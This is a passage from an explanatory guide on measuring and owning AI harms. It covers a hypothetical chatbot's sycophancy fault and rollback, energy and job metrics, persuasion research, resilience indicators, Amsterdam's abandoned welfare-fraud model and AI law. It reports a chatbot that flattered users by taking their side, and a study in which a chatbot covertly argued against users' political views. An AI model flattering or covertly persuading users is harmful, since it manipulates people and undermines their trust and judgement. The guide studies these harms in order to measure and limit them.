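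An analyst checks this against the baseline, in which the classifier flags 18.75 per cent of break-up conversations and 10 per cent of the others. At those rates, 600 break-up conversations and 1,400 others would produce about 253 flags (112.5 + 140), which is below even the warning level of 264. The video therefore explains only about 18 of the 83 extra flags. The rates have also risen within each group, to 25 per cent for break-up conversations and 12 per cent for the others, which a change in the mix of topics can't explain.

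Meanwhile, graders read a random 100 of the flagged conversations and judge 72 of them sycophantic. If the classifier had merely started raising more false alarms, they would have found about 45. At 2 pm the owner orders the rollback, and by 5 pm every user has the previous version. The classifier flags 249 of 2,000 conversations sampled from the next 24 hours, about what the company would expect with so many break-ups.

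The new model now appears to be the cause, since flattery rose when it was introduced and fell when it was removed. But a developer had also added an instruction for the chatbot to keep replies under 80 words, so from Tuesday to Thursday the team tests both models with and without that instruction on the same 500 saved conversations, and people grade the replies.

| Flattering replies out of 500 | Old model | New model |
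|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 45 | 47 |
| With the line | 70 | 74 |

The line increases flattery by more than half with either model, and switching to the new model has almost no effect. The chatbot had been leaving out the other person's side of the story to keep its replies short. The developer added the line after the release test, and nobody thought of an edited instruction as a new version.

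Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026, when it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, with an instruction limiting the length of replies. Unlike the chatbot company, Anthropic had tested its instruction before release. Those tests ran for weeks and found no problem. Staff later removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. The chatbot company therefore can't assume that its existing release test would have caught the problem with its own line.

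On Friday the owner decides to keep the new model and drop the line. The new version has to pass the full release test before it goes to an initial 5 per cent of users. The head of risk agrees.

The faulty version handled about 220,000 relationship conversations before the rollback. After leaving out the effect of the video and correcting for the classifier's errors, the company calculates that the fault added flattery to 4.3 per cent of them ((318 − 253) ÷ 2,000 ÷ 0.75), or about 9,500 conversations. The company can't identify them all without searching private conversations, so it messages everyone who used the chatbot that week, explaining that the chatbot was too quick to take people's side and offering a fresh answer to any question. Some users will already have ended a relationship, which a fresh answer won't undo.

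The owner changes the register so that any edit to the instructions counts as a new version, the release test includes one-sided accounts of arguments, and staff check 2,000 conversations from the first day after every release. If staff had checked conversations on the first day and the response had been just as fast, there would have been fewer than 2,000 extra flattering conversations.

### When to retire a metric

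A register that only grows will eventually contain figures that nobody reads. The company should retire a metric if the company has removed the feature that caused the harm, or if no result would change what anyone does. It should also retire a metric that no longer tracks the harm. The August survey could show that this has happened to the early signal for dependence.

Participants in the NIST workshops raised the related problems of Goodhart's law and the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to get. A metric that staff have learned to satisfy without helping users needs replacing, even if its results look excellent. But a long run of good results isn't enough reason to drop a test, because the next update could break the control.

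When the company replaces a metric, it should run the old and new versions side by side for about three months, so that a change in method isn't mistaken for a change in the chatbot. The register should record the old metric's last value and the reason for retiring it. The head of risk should approve the decision, because an owner may want to drop a metric that keeps failing.

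## Effects that no single organisation can measure or control

The chatbot company found its June fault because it could count the bad replies in its own conversations. Some effects of AI never show up in any single organisation's records. Suppose 200 companies in a region install phone bots like the water company's, and each hires four fewer people that year. Nobody is laid off and no company notices anything unusual, but the region has 800 fewer openings, and no applicant can identify a particular job lost to a bot. A statistics office holds the figures that might reveal the change, such as how long school-leavers take to find work.

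The usual method is hard to apply here at almost every step. The water company can write an impact statement about school-leavers, but someone else holds the data that would prove it wrong. Interest rates, as well as bots, could push youth unemployment past a threshold. No manager at the company has the authority to act on unemployment in the region, so none can own it.

### What NIST found on large-scale impacts

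Rao and colleagues describe these difficulties in their report for NIST but don't try to solve them. They limited the report to AI systems and the parts that interact directly with them, which leaves out social indicators and economic trends.

They found no settled metrics for benefits to people. Workshop participants were still asking "how to define impact?", and according to research they cite, little is known about how organisations can build measures of well-being into their work. The chatbot company could report hours of use, but that figure wouldn't distinguish a lonely user from a contented one if both spend an hour a day on the app.

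Incident logs don't help much either when harm is spread thinly across many users. Suppose 10 per cent of the chatbot's two million users fall out badly with a relative in an ordinary year, and its one-sided advice raises that to 10.1 per cent. That is 2,000 more users, but none of the 202,000 who fell out with a relative could tell whether the advice caused it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to track. Their developer may be unable to see how people use them, and one participant called them "impossible to retract".

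Even when every company in a chain is known, each usually sees only its own part. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a third system writes a reply based on that classification. The employer then receives a formal report about a moment of stress. Each component may have passed its own tests, and a company that checks only its own component would find nothing to fix.

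### Separating contribution from outcome

A company can still make progress by separating its own contribution from the overall change in society. Its contribution is what its systems and decisions add to the effect, and the company can measure this, assign it an owner and set a threshold for it. The overall change has many causes, and the company can only follow it in other people's data or help them measure it.

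| Concern | Contribution the organisation can own | Outcome it can follow | Who has the outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Posts it left empty because AI does the work | Employment and pay, especially of young workers | Statistics offices and tax authorities |
| Public opinion | Share of replies that push one side of a political question | What people think about policies and how they vote | Pollsters and academic researchers |
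| Information people rely on | Share of wrong answers to 1,000 factual questions | What the public believes, and where people get their news | Survey researchers and media regulators |
| Energy and water | Kilowatt-hours and litres used to answer requests | Regional electricity demand, emissions and river levels | Grid operators and water authorities |

A company could use the split as an excuse to measure only the convenient half. To prevent that, its register can list the outcome beside the contribution, name someone to check the outcome each year, and state what change in the outcome would make the company tighten its own threshold.

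### Jobs

Counting layoffs can miss most of AI's effect on jobs. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Anthropic's Claude models. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

The water company could estimate its contribution from the number of posts. Suppose it had 100 call-centre staff last year. Twenty left and it hired only five, so it now has 85. Calls, including those the bot answers, fell by 5 per cent.

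posts replaced = (last year's posts × this year's calls ÷ last year's calls) − this year's posts

= (100 × 0.95) − 85 = 10

The company laid off nobody, but ten posts have gone for reasons other than the fall in calls. This estimate assumes that staffing would have followed the number of calls and that nothing else, such as opening hours, changed. The head of customer service can own this figure. The company might agree that if the figure rises above ten, it will offer retraining before it leaves any more vacancies unfilled.

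Some employers already publish related figures. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. The two trends coincided, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other, and an AI developer is not a typical employer. Any large employer could still track the same two numbers.

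A provider, by contrast, sees the tasks that people bring to its model but not what their employers do next. Anthropic (2026) tries to narrow that gap in the latest report of its Economic Index, from June. Earlier reports used seven-day samples of conversations, while this one uses continuous sampling and classifies what each conversation produced, such as a document or code. Anthropic also surveyed users and linked about 9,700 people's answers to up to 20 of each person's recent sessions, using a system designed to protect their privacy.

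Ten per cent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their job within a year. That is slightly below the normal US rate of job loss, though most of them do office work, which is usually more secure. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues than about themselves. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects, but people who are enthusiastic about AI may delegate more.

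The survey can't show what is happening to workers in general. About 30 per cent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of US employees, and only 12 per cent were women. Someone whose job disappeared because a competitor adopted Claude probably isn't in the sample. Anthropic expects Claude's economic impact to show up in employment and productivity statistics as much as in its usage logs.

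### Energy and water

Energy looks easier, because a meter can measure it and kilowatt-hours from different companies can be added together. The basic formula is:

total energy = number of requests × average energy per request

The average is hard to estimate because requests differ so much. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published estimates, gives the reference values in the second column below. The rest of the table applies them to 10 million requests a day, with an illustrative mix of tasks.

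| Type of request | Watt-hours each (range) | Requests a day | Megawatt-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | 8,900,000 | 3.0 |
| Answer from a model that reasons at length first | 4.7 (1.1–34) | 1,000,000 | 4.7 |
| Task delegated to an AI agent | 150 (60–290) | 100,000 | 15.0 |
| Total | | 10,000,000 | 22.7 |

Agent tasks make up 1 per cent of the requests but use about two-thirds of the energy. The average request uses 2.3 watt-hours, nearly seven times as much as the median one, so a company that published only the median would make its energy use look much lower than it is. The total is uncertain. It would be 8.5 megawatt-hours using the low end of every range and 72 using the high end, and the figure for agents comes from a single source.

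Over a year, 22.7 megawatt-hours a day adds up to about 8,300 megawatt-hours. If we assume, for illustration, that each kilowatt-hour causes 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions and uses two litres of water, the company's contribution is about 3,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 17 million litres of water. The water use matters more if the data centre is in a dry region.

Customers often can't work out their own share of AI's energy use. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), a project that used AI agents for chemical engineering, tried to estimate the energy used in 63 agent sessions, but the model's provider publishes no energy data. The text the agents wrote accounted for about 3.3 kilowatt-hours. The agents also reread stored text many times, and counting every rereading as new input raised the estimate to 116 kilowatt-hours.

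A standard conversion rate wouldn't solve this, because the same amount of text can take very different amounts of energy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested an agent working through its steps in sequence and found that it used 63 times as much energy per token (a word or piece of a word) as a fully loaded server. The chatbot company therefore needs meter readings from whoever runs its computers, and it can ask for them in the contract.

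Measuring energy per request can also lead an organisation to choose the less efficient model. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes an alternative, energy per successful goal, which divides the energy of all attempts, including failures, by the number of goals achieved. If a small model uses 2 watt-hours per attempt and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, it uses 5 watt-hours per success. A larger model that uses 4 watt-hours per attempt and succeeds 90 per cent of the time uses about 4.4 watt-hours per success.

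Greater efficiency doesn't guarantee a smaller footprint. Google says the energy used by the median text prompt in its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in 12 months. A company whose average energy per request fell by the same factor would still use more energy if its requests grew 34-fold, so it needs a threshold for total energy use as well.

*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes "eco gates", which make carbon and water budgets a condition for moving an AI system to its next stage. The paper includes a plan for testing whether the gates work, but no results yet. The chatbot company could adopt a simple version now by having the head of infrastructure send easy questions to a smaller model whenever energy use exceeds 25 megawatt-hours a day.

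### Public opinion

A chatbot can change someone's opinion only if the person receives a persuasive message and then accepts it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both steps. Most experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to discuss a chosen subject. For instance, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. A provider can run such a test on its own model, but it would learn little from the result about how often persuasion happens in ordinary use.

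Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, set out to measure both steps. They built a working chatbot with web search and voice, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in three US states. Only 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

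- For 1,422 people, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- Another 1,106 people used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to mention when people ask about work or money. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

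After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the covert message, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's app. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention of basic income. Low exposure explains only part of the result. People who did receive the covert argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations on a scale combining three questions, about a fifth of the 0.36 produced by the open conversation. The covert argument was also weaker because it was made in passing, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

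Despite this effort, the 1-point estimate is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to swing a close election. The three-question scale was more precise and barely detected an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. Detecting a 1-point change in support with 80 per cent power would have required about 37,000 people to finish the study, compared with the 2,566 who did. At the same response rate, that means sending about 72 million invitations. A company the size of the chatbot's maker can't run a study that large for every political issue.

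The experiment covered one issue and used a deliberately restrained instruction, but a company could train a model to be more persuasive or cover several issues at once. Participants also knew they might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. The first effect was so small that the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows whether either effect lasted.

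Checking the company's contribution takes much less work. As Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can send it the same questions repeatedly and look for a change. The chatbot company could put 500 political questions to each new version, half worded from each side. The head of model behaviour would hold back any version that favoured one side more often than an agreed limit allowed. The test would catch a slanted instruction before it reached users who ask such questions, even if there were very few of them.

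### Indicators of a company's effect on resilience

Companies also affect how well society copes when AI goes wrong. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which researchers first applied to Australia in 2025, rates a country's vulnerability to AI risks, its ability to cope with a shock, and its ability to adapt over time. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) turns the framework into 16 indicators for companies that deploy AI agents. Four cover vulnerability, such as how much agents may do without approval; four cover coping, such as whether the company can stop an agent; and eight cover adapting, including outside testing and the publication of incidents.

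A test of the indicators on Microsoft searched 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and, after manual review, found 142 relevant excerpts. Coverage was strongest on the aspects of resilience that matched Microsoft's products, such as security tools and digital identities for agents, and weakest on commitments that might cost the company money, such as emergency shutdown or compensation for people harmed.

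This pattern is plausible, but the indicators don't yet qualify as metrics because Simons and colleagues have not tested whether independent reviewers would code the documents alike. Their paper shows how readings can differ. They write that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, yet the evidence they list under that indicator includes software that detects and stops risky actions.

Counting excerpts would make things worse, as these examples show. The last column suggests numbers that a company could collect itself.

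| Indicator | What the Microsoft documents contained | A more useful number |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | 25 excerpts, the most for any indicator, but no ban on releasing models in the highest risk tier | Share of models over a threshold that the company held back |
| Error remediation | 15 excerpts, mostly about fixing security problems | Share of people with confirmed harm who received a correction or payment within 30 days |
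| Incident disclosure | Thin and inconsistent reporting | Share of internally recorded incidents that the company published |

The indicators measure what a company discloses, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Nobody has tested whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. None of the 16 indicators covers jobs or energy, so the chatbot company would still need its own metrics for both. For now, the framework works best as a list of questions to put to a company.

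### Who should own the outcome

One view is that companies should be responsible only for what they control. If the water company had to answer for regional employment, it would be blamed for recessions and credited with booms without learning anything about its bot. There is also a democratic argument, since few people would want a chatbot company to decide how many call-centre jobs a region should have or what voters ought to believe.

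The opposing view is that this leaves the largest effects without an owner. If ten data centres each have permission to take 5 per cent of a river's summer flow, all ten can stay within their limits while the river loses half that flow. Companies also have little reason to fill the gap voluntarily. Simons and colleagues cite the argument that organisations underinvest in resilience because its benefits are spread widely. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that AI makers and deployers lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people.

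A company also partly chooses how much it controls. A provider that keeps no usage records, or whose contracts make customers responsible for safe use, formally controls less. Simons and colleagues found that guidance in the Microsoft documents moved responsibility for safe deployment to customers. Some customers may be better placed to prevent harm, but many, like the bank, can't retrain the model.

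The first view seems right about who can act on a contribution, and the second about what happens if nobody adds the contributions up. A water authority can limit the total taken from the river and divide it among the users. Each company should then report its use honestly and accept a lower limit when the river runs low. Employment and public opinion have no such simple total, and a government target for public opinion would be more alarming than the chatbot's influence on it. For these effects, public bodies can at least pay for independent measurement, and legislators can decide what to do about the results.

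### Shared measurement and public statistics

A group of companies may be able to afford measurements that are too expensive for one. Ten providers could each recruit 3,700 people for the same persuasion experiment, reaching the 37,000 needed to detect a 1-point effect. An independent team would have to run it, because every provider would prefer to find no effect.

Pooling also helps with complaints. Twenty people at each of 50 companies may report that a chatbot made a family argument worse, and each company may dismiss its 20 reports as chance. A regulator with all 1,000 reports could look for a common cause. But companies may fear lawsuits or want to protect trade secrets, and Rao and colleagues report that companies have little incentive to share incidents. A legal duty to report would probably work better than asking companies to share voluntarily.

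Disclosure is most useful when outsiders can combine it with other data. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo matched Anthropic's published usage data to wages and employment in 321 US occupations. They compared changes in occupations that use AI heavily with changes in the others. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in the heavy-use group, and they detected no effect on employment.

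The result is tentative. The estimated effect was largest among low-paid workers, whose wage growth may have slowed for other reasons, such as the end of unusually large pay rises after the pandemic. One provider's users may also not represent AI use across a whole occupation. Still, finding this effect required both Anthropic's usage logs and the statistics office's data.

Companies need to agree on what their energy figures include before they publish them. One company may count only the chips that run the model, while another adds cooling and idle machines, so nobody can sensibly add or compare the two figures. Totals by type of task and by region would be more useful than another figure for median energy per query.

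Public surveys can reach people whom no AI provider has data on. A statistics office could ask a random sample of workers whether AI has taken over any of their tasks, and ask employers how many vacancies they left unfilled because of it. This would cover open-weight models too, because respondents don't need to know which model was involved. The results would arrive months late, and employers may be wrong about why they left a vacancy unfilled.

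The water company's register can use such a survey even though the company cannot control the result. Its jobs entry might assign the head of human resources to read the regional figures each March. If employment among people under 25 has fallen by more than 3 percentage points in two years, the company has a month to review its limit of ten posts, even if no one can show that phone bots caused the fall.

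## A real case: Amsterdam's welfare application model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for closer review. The city measured the model's errors across different groups, tested it on real applicants in 2023, and abandoned it that November. Few concerns about AI are measured and acted on in this way, and outsiders can rarely follow the process when they are. Here the city shared its code, documents and results with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

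*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), which the Pulitzer Center has republished, gives the fullest narrative. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis. Data protection law kept the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers, but the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences between groups deserve some caution.

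### What the city wanted, and who objected

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. These investigations can delay payments, and more than half find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

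City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's own account in *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), the council thought it discriminatory to treat a person's age as a sign of fraud. It also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a small share of irregular applications, which it put at about 3 per cent. It objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control as well.

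The developers removed age and some other variables and continued. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had approved the project. The elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, saw the plan in February 2023. He wrote to officials that correcting the model for migrants as a whole could still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. But he objected mainly to judging people by data on past behaviour at all.

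### The model and its measure of fairness

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see which inputs raised a score. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

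The city then had to decide what would count as unfair. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common fairness measures for the first version of the model, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: share of all applicants flagged | 34.6 per cent | 53.0 per cent |
| False positive share: share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7 per cent | 17.7 per cent |
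| False positive rate: share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9 per cent | 43.9 per cent |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that were wrong | 39.6 per cent | 33.3 per cent |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city could not satisfy every measure at once, as in the COMPAS dispute over reoffending scores.

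The city chose the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that metric too focused on the efficiency of the predictions. This is a good example of basing the choice of metric on the harm. But the measure leaves out people the model should have flagged and didn't. They may end up with debts, which the project was meant to prevent.

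The figures also allow a comparison between the first model and random selection. Investigators labelled about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications in this data as worth investigating, so flagging non-Dutch applicants at random would have been right about 60 per cent of the time. The model was right 67 per cent of the time. For Dutch applicants, the corresponding figures are 47 per cent for random flagging and 60 per cent for the model.

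### From the first test to the pilot

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes in the same way, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a model.

| Stage | Who was more likely to get a wrong flag | How well it selected applications |
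|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women | More than half of investigations found nothing |
| First model, 2022 | Non-Dutch applicants (by 30 per cent), people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) and men (by 14 per cent) | Not reported separately |
| Corrected model, on test data | Almost no gap by nationality | 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, by the city's figures |
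| Corrected model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals, women (by 22 per cent) and people with children | More applications flagged, and no better than caseworkers at choosing them |

The developers corrected the model by reweighting, which makes some past cases count more in training and others less. The table below shows the standard version of the technique with invented numbers, but Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions.

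| Past investigations | Cases | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western nationality, worth investigating | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
| Western nationality, nothing wrong | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western nationality, worth investigating | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western nationality, nothing wrong | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |

Before reweighting, 45 per cent of the Western cases and 60 per cent of the non-Western ones were worth investigating. Afterwards, the share was 51 per cent in both groups, so the model should be much less likely to treat anything associated with nationality as a warning sign.

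On the test data, this nearly closed the gap the city was trying to close, but it widened the gap in the false discovery rate. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked. The city did not try to correct the bias against men.

The pilot then ran for a few months in 2023 and was over by September, though the exact dates vary between sources. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

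The sources also disagree about how well the model performed. Goelzer writes that it appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations had increased, the hit rate had barely changed, and the model was biased against new groups. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because it published its code and the underlying totals, while Goelzer gives no figures. But neither account rests on a clean comparison. According to the technical analysis, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so there was nothing to compare it with over the same months. Guo and colleagues, however, write that a person reviewed each application alongside the model.

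### Why the correction did not last

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations of people whom caseworkers already suspected. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. In the pilot the model had to score every applicant, and weights that balance two groups among suspects may not balance them among ordinary applicants.

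The difference between suspects and applicants probably explains why the model flagged too many people. The published figures imply that the first version caught 44 per cent of the Dutch applications worth investigating and wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the rest. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 new applications are worth investigating. At those rates, the model would flag 22 of the 50 and 246 of the other 950. The pilot seems to have gone better than this, since the model's hit rate stayed close to the caseworkers'. Lighthouse Reports thinks the 0.56 cut-off was too low and would have been easy to raise.

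It is harder to explain why the bias reversed in the pilot, where the gap opened against Dutch people. The change in population should, if anything, have pushed it the other way. In the test data, a smaller proportion of non-Dutch than Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so equal false positive shares meant that the model was wrongly flagging a larger fraction of the non-Dutch applicants in that position. Among ordinary applicants, most of whom have nothing to investigate, that should have reopened the gap against non-Dutch people.

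Nobody has established the cause. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants in ways that the weights didn't allow for. The measure of bias may also have been skewed. A flag counts as wrong when a member of staff decides there was nothing to investigate, and the city admitted that such labels were open to subjective interpretation. If staff found reasons to investigate non-Dutch applicants more readily, fewer flags against them would count as mistakes, and the model would look biased against Dutch people. The caseworkers' own results showed the same pattern of bias against Dutch nationals and women, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

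Some of the reversal may also be due to chance, given the size of the pilot. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22 per cent higher rate for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap that big about one time in six.

Choosing an explainable model didn't help much with any of this. Staff could see why one person had a high score, but they couldn't tell from that why the mistakes had moved from one group to another.

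### What the city had settled in advance

Amsterdam described the pilot in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms. The *Researchworthiness* entry lists several impact assessments, including one on human rights, and records the city's promise to monitor the model closely. This entry and the other accounts are enough to partly reconstruct the case.

| Element | Before the pilot | During or after it |
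|---|---|---|
| Metric | False positive share by group | The journalists added parents |
| Controls | Restricted inputs, reweighting, staff training, and a human check of every flagged application | No change reported |
| Cut-off for flagging | A score of 0.56, with no published reason for that value | The journalists judged it too low |
| Limit on bias | No published figure | Still under discussion in October 2023 |
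| Owner | Paul de Koning, a consultant, managed the pilot. The register gives only a shared email address | Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, made the decision to stop |
| Stop condition | The team knew that bias it couldn't correct would end the project | Groot Wassink stopped it in late November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024 |
| Repair for people wrongly flagged | None described | None described |

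So the city had a metric, a baseline, several controls, and someone with the power to stop the pilot. It had also set four goals: detect more unlawful applications, reduce false positives, reduce bias, and make decisions easier to explain. But the published documents give no numbers for these goals. They don't state how large a gap between groups would have been too large, or how many applications the city thought it needed to detect such a gap.

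In Goelzer's account, Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not prevent unintended discrimination "with certainty". That condition is the closest thing to a limit, but it isn't clear when the city set it. It is a seriously flawed threshold because no pilot of any size could meet it. An official could use it to stop the project at any time, and the developers couldn't know what result would be good enough. De Koning and others on the team wanted to keep testing and refining the model, for perhaps another 12 months.

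The city's general rules were unfinished too. Its *Fairness Handbook* explained how to carry out a bias analysis and which metrics to consider. But in October 2023, after the pilot, the local audit office was still asking the city's executive to discuss with the council how much certainty about bias to aim for. The executive's reply, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), promised to clarify who must do which bias analysis and when, and to have high-risk algorithms sent to the executive for approval. This suggests that the city had no general rule on either point when the pilot began, though the reply doesn't mention Smart Check, so the team may have had its own arrangements.

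The register is a weak record of what happened. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected applications better than staff did. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use, but it still includes these claimed advantages and omits the pilot's results.

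### What people have concluded from it

One reading is that the process worked. The city tested the model on a limited scale, found that it didn't deliver, and dropped it before it could affect many more people. It roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The health service, the tax office and most companies would probably be better off if more of their projects ended like this. Still, some applicants in the pilot faced investigations because of a model that proved no better than a caseworker. The outcome also depended heavily on one politician. Groot Wassink later told the council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. An official less exposed to criticism might have given the team its 12 months.

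De Zwart and the Participation Council draw a different lesson. They had asked whether the city should score welfare applicants at all, and the city responded by improving the scoring. De Zwart said the city had used every tool in the "responsible-AI tool kit" and had still gone ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, worried that the protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. The Participation Council's advice did lead to changes in the variables, and Goelzer says citizen participation played a crucial role for that reason. But the advice was to stop, and the city took another 20 months to do so.

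This criticism seems largely right, although the city could have tracked part of the council's objection as a metric. Disproportion depends partly on how many people the city investigates for each error it finds, and the city could have agreed to end the pilot if that number didn't improve. It didn't improve, according to the journalists' figures. The rest of the objection was about rights and trust, which no bias score could have resolved. Other recipients may feel the same way. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

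Another reason Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is uneasy about the decision is that the city went back to caseworkers whose mistakes, by its own analysis, fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The caseworkers couldn't have met a standard of certainty either, and nobody had asked them to. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, didn't defend them and said her group had always called the existing process discriminatory.

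The city did much less about its caseworkers' bias than about the model's, though the comparison isn't quite even, since a model, like the CV-screening tool, repeats its mistakes across every application. In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not fully prevent bias because everyone has some. He pointed to training and to the rule that a second person checks each decision. The city was also adding an indicator, the share of people who feel that it treated them correctly, though he acknowledged that this won't reveal racism or discrimination. Complaints reveal little more. From 2021 to 2023, the city received 301 about how staff had treated people, but it doesn't sort them by type, and only four since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description.

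The letter's most useful proposal is a pilot that adds random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show the overall error rate in each group's applications. The city needs these rates to judge its caseworkers, and Smart Check's developers lacked them when they trained their model on applicants already under suspicion. But the pilot would also mean investigating some people without any reason to suspect them, which is the burden the city had set out to reduce. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

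## What the law requires and how to check that the work was done

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check before the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. A city that buys a similar model now will eventually have to assess its effects on people's rights, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor it in use. But the Act doesn't require the city to decide in advance how large a gap between groups is too large, which is the decision missing from Amsterdam's published documents.

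Rules for government AI in the United States and Canada leave a similar gap. The table compares the AI Act with US federal memorandum M-25-21 and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The AI Act also covers private companies, while the other two bind only federal bodies.

| Step | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | US memorandum M-25-21, for high-impact AI | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
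| Assessment | Some deployers assess effects on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) | Agencies complete an impact assessment before deployment | Departments complete and publish the Algorithmic Impact Assessment |
| Named responsibility | Deployers give oversight to people with competence and authority (Article 26) | An official signs to accept the risk | The senior official in charge of the programme answers for it |
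| Measurement | Providers test against metrics and thresholds they choose (Article 9) | Agencies test before deployment | Departments test for bias before launch |
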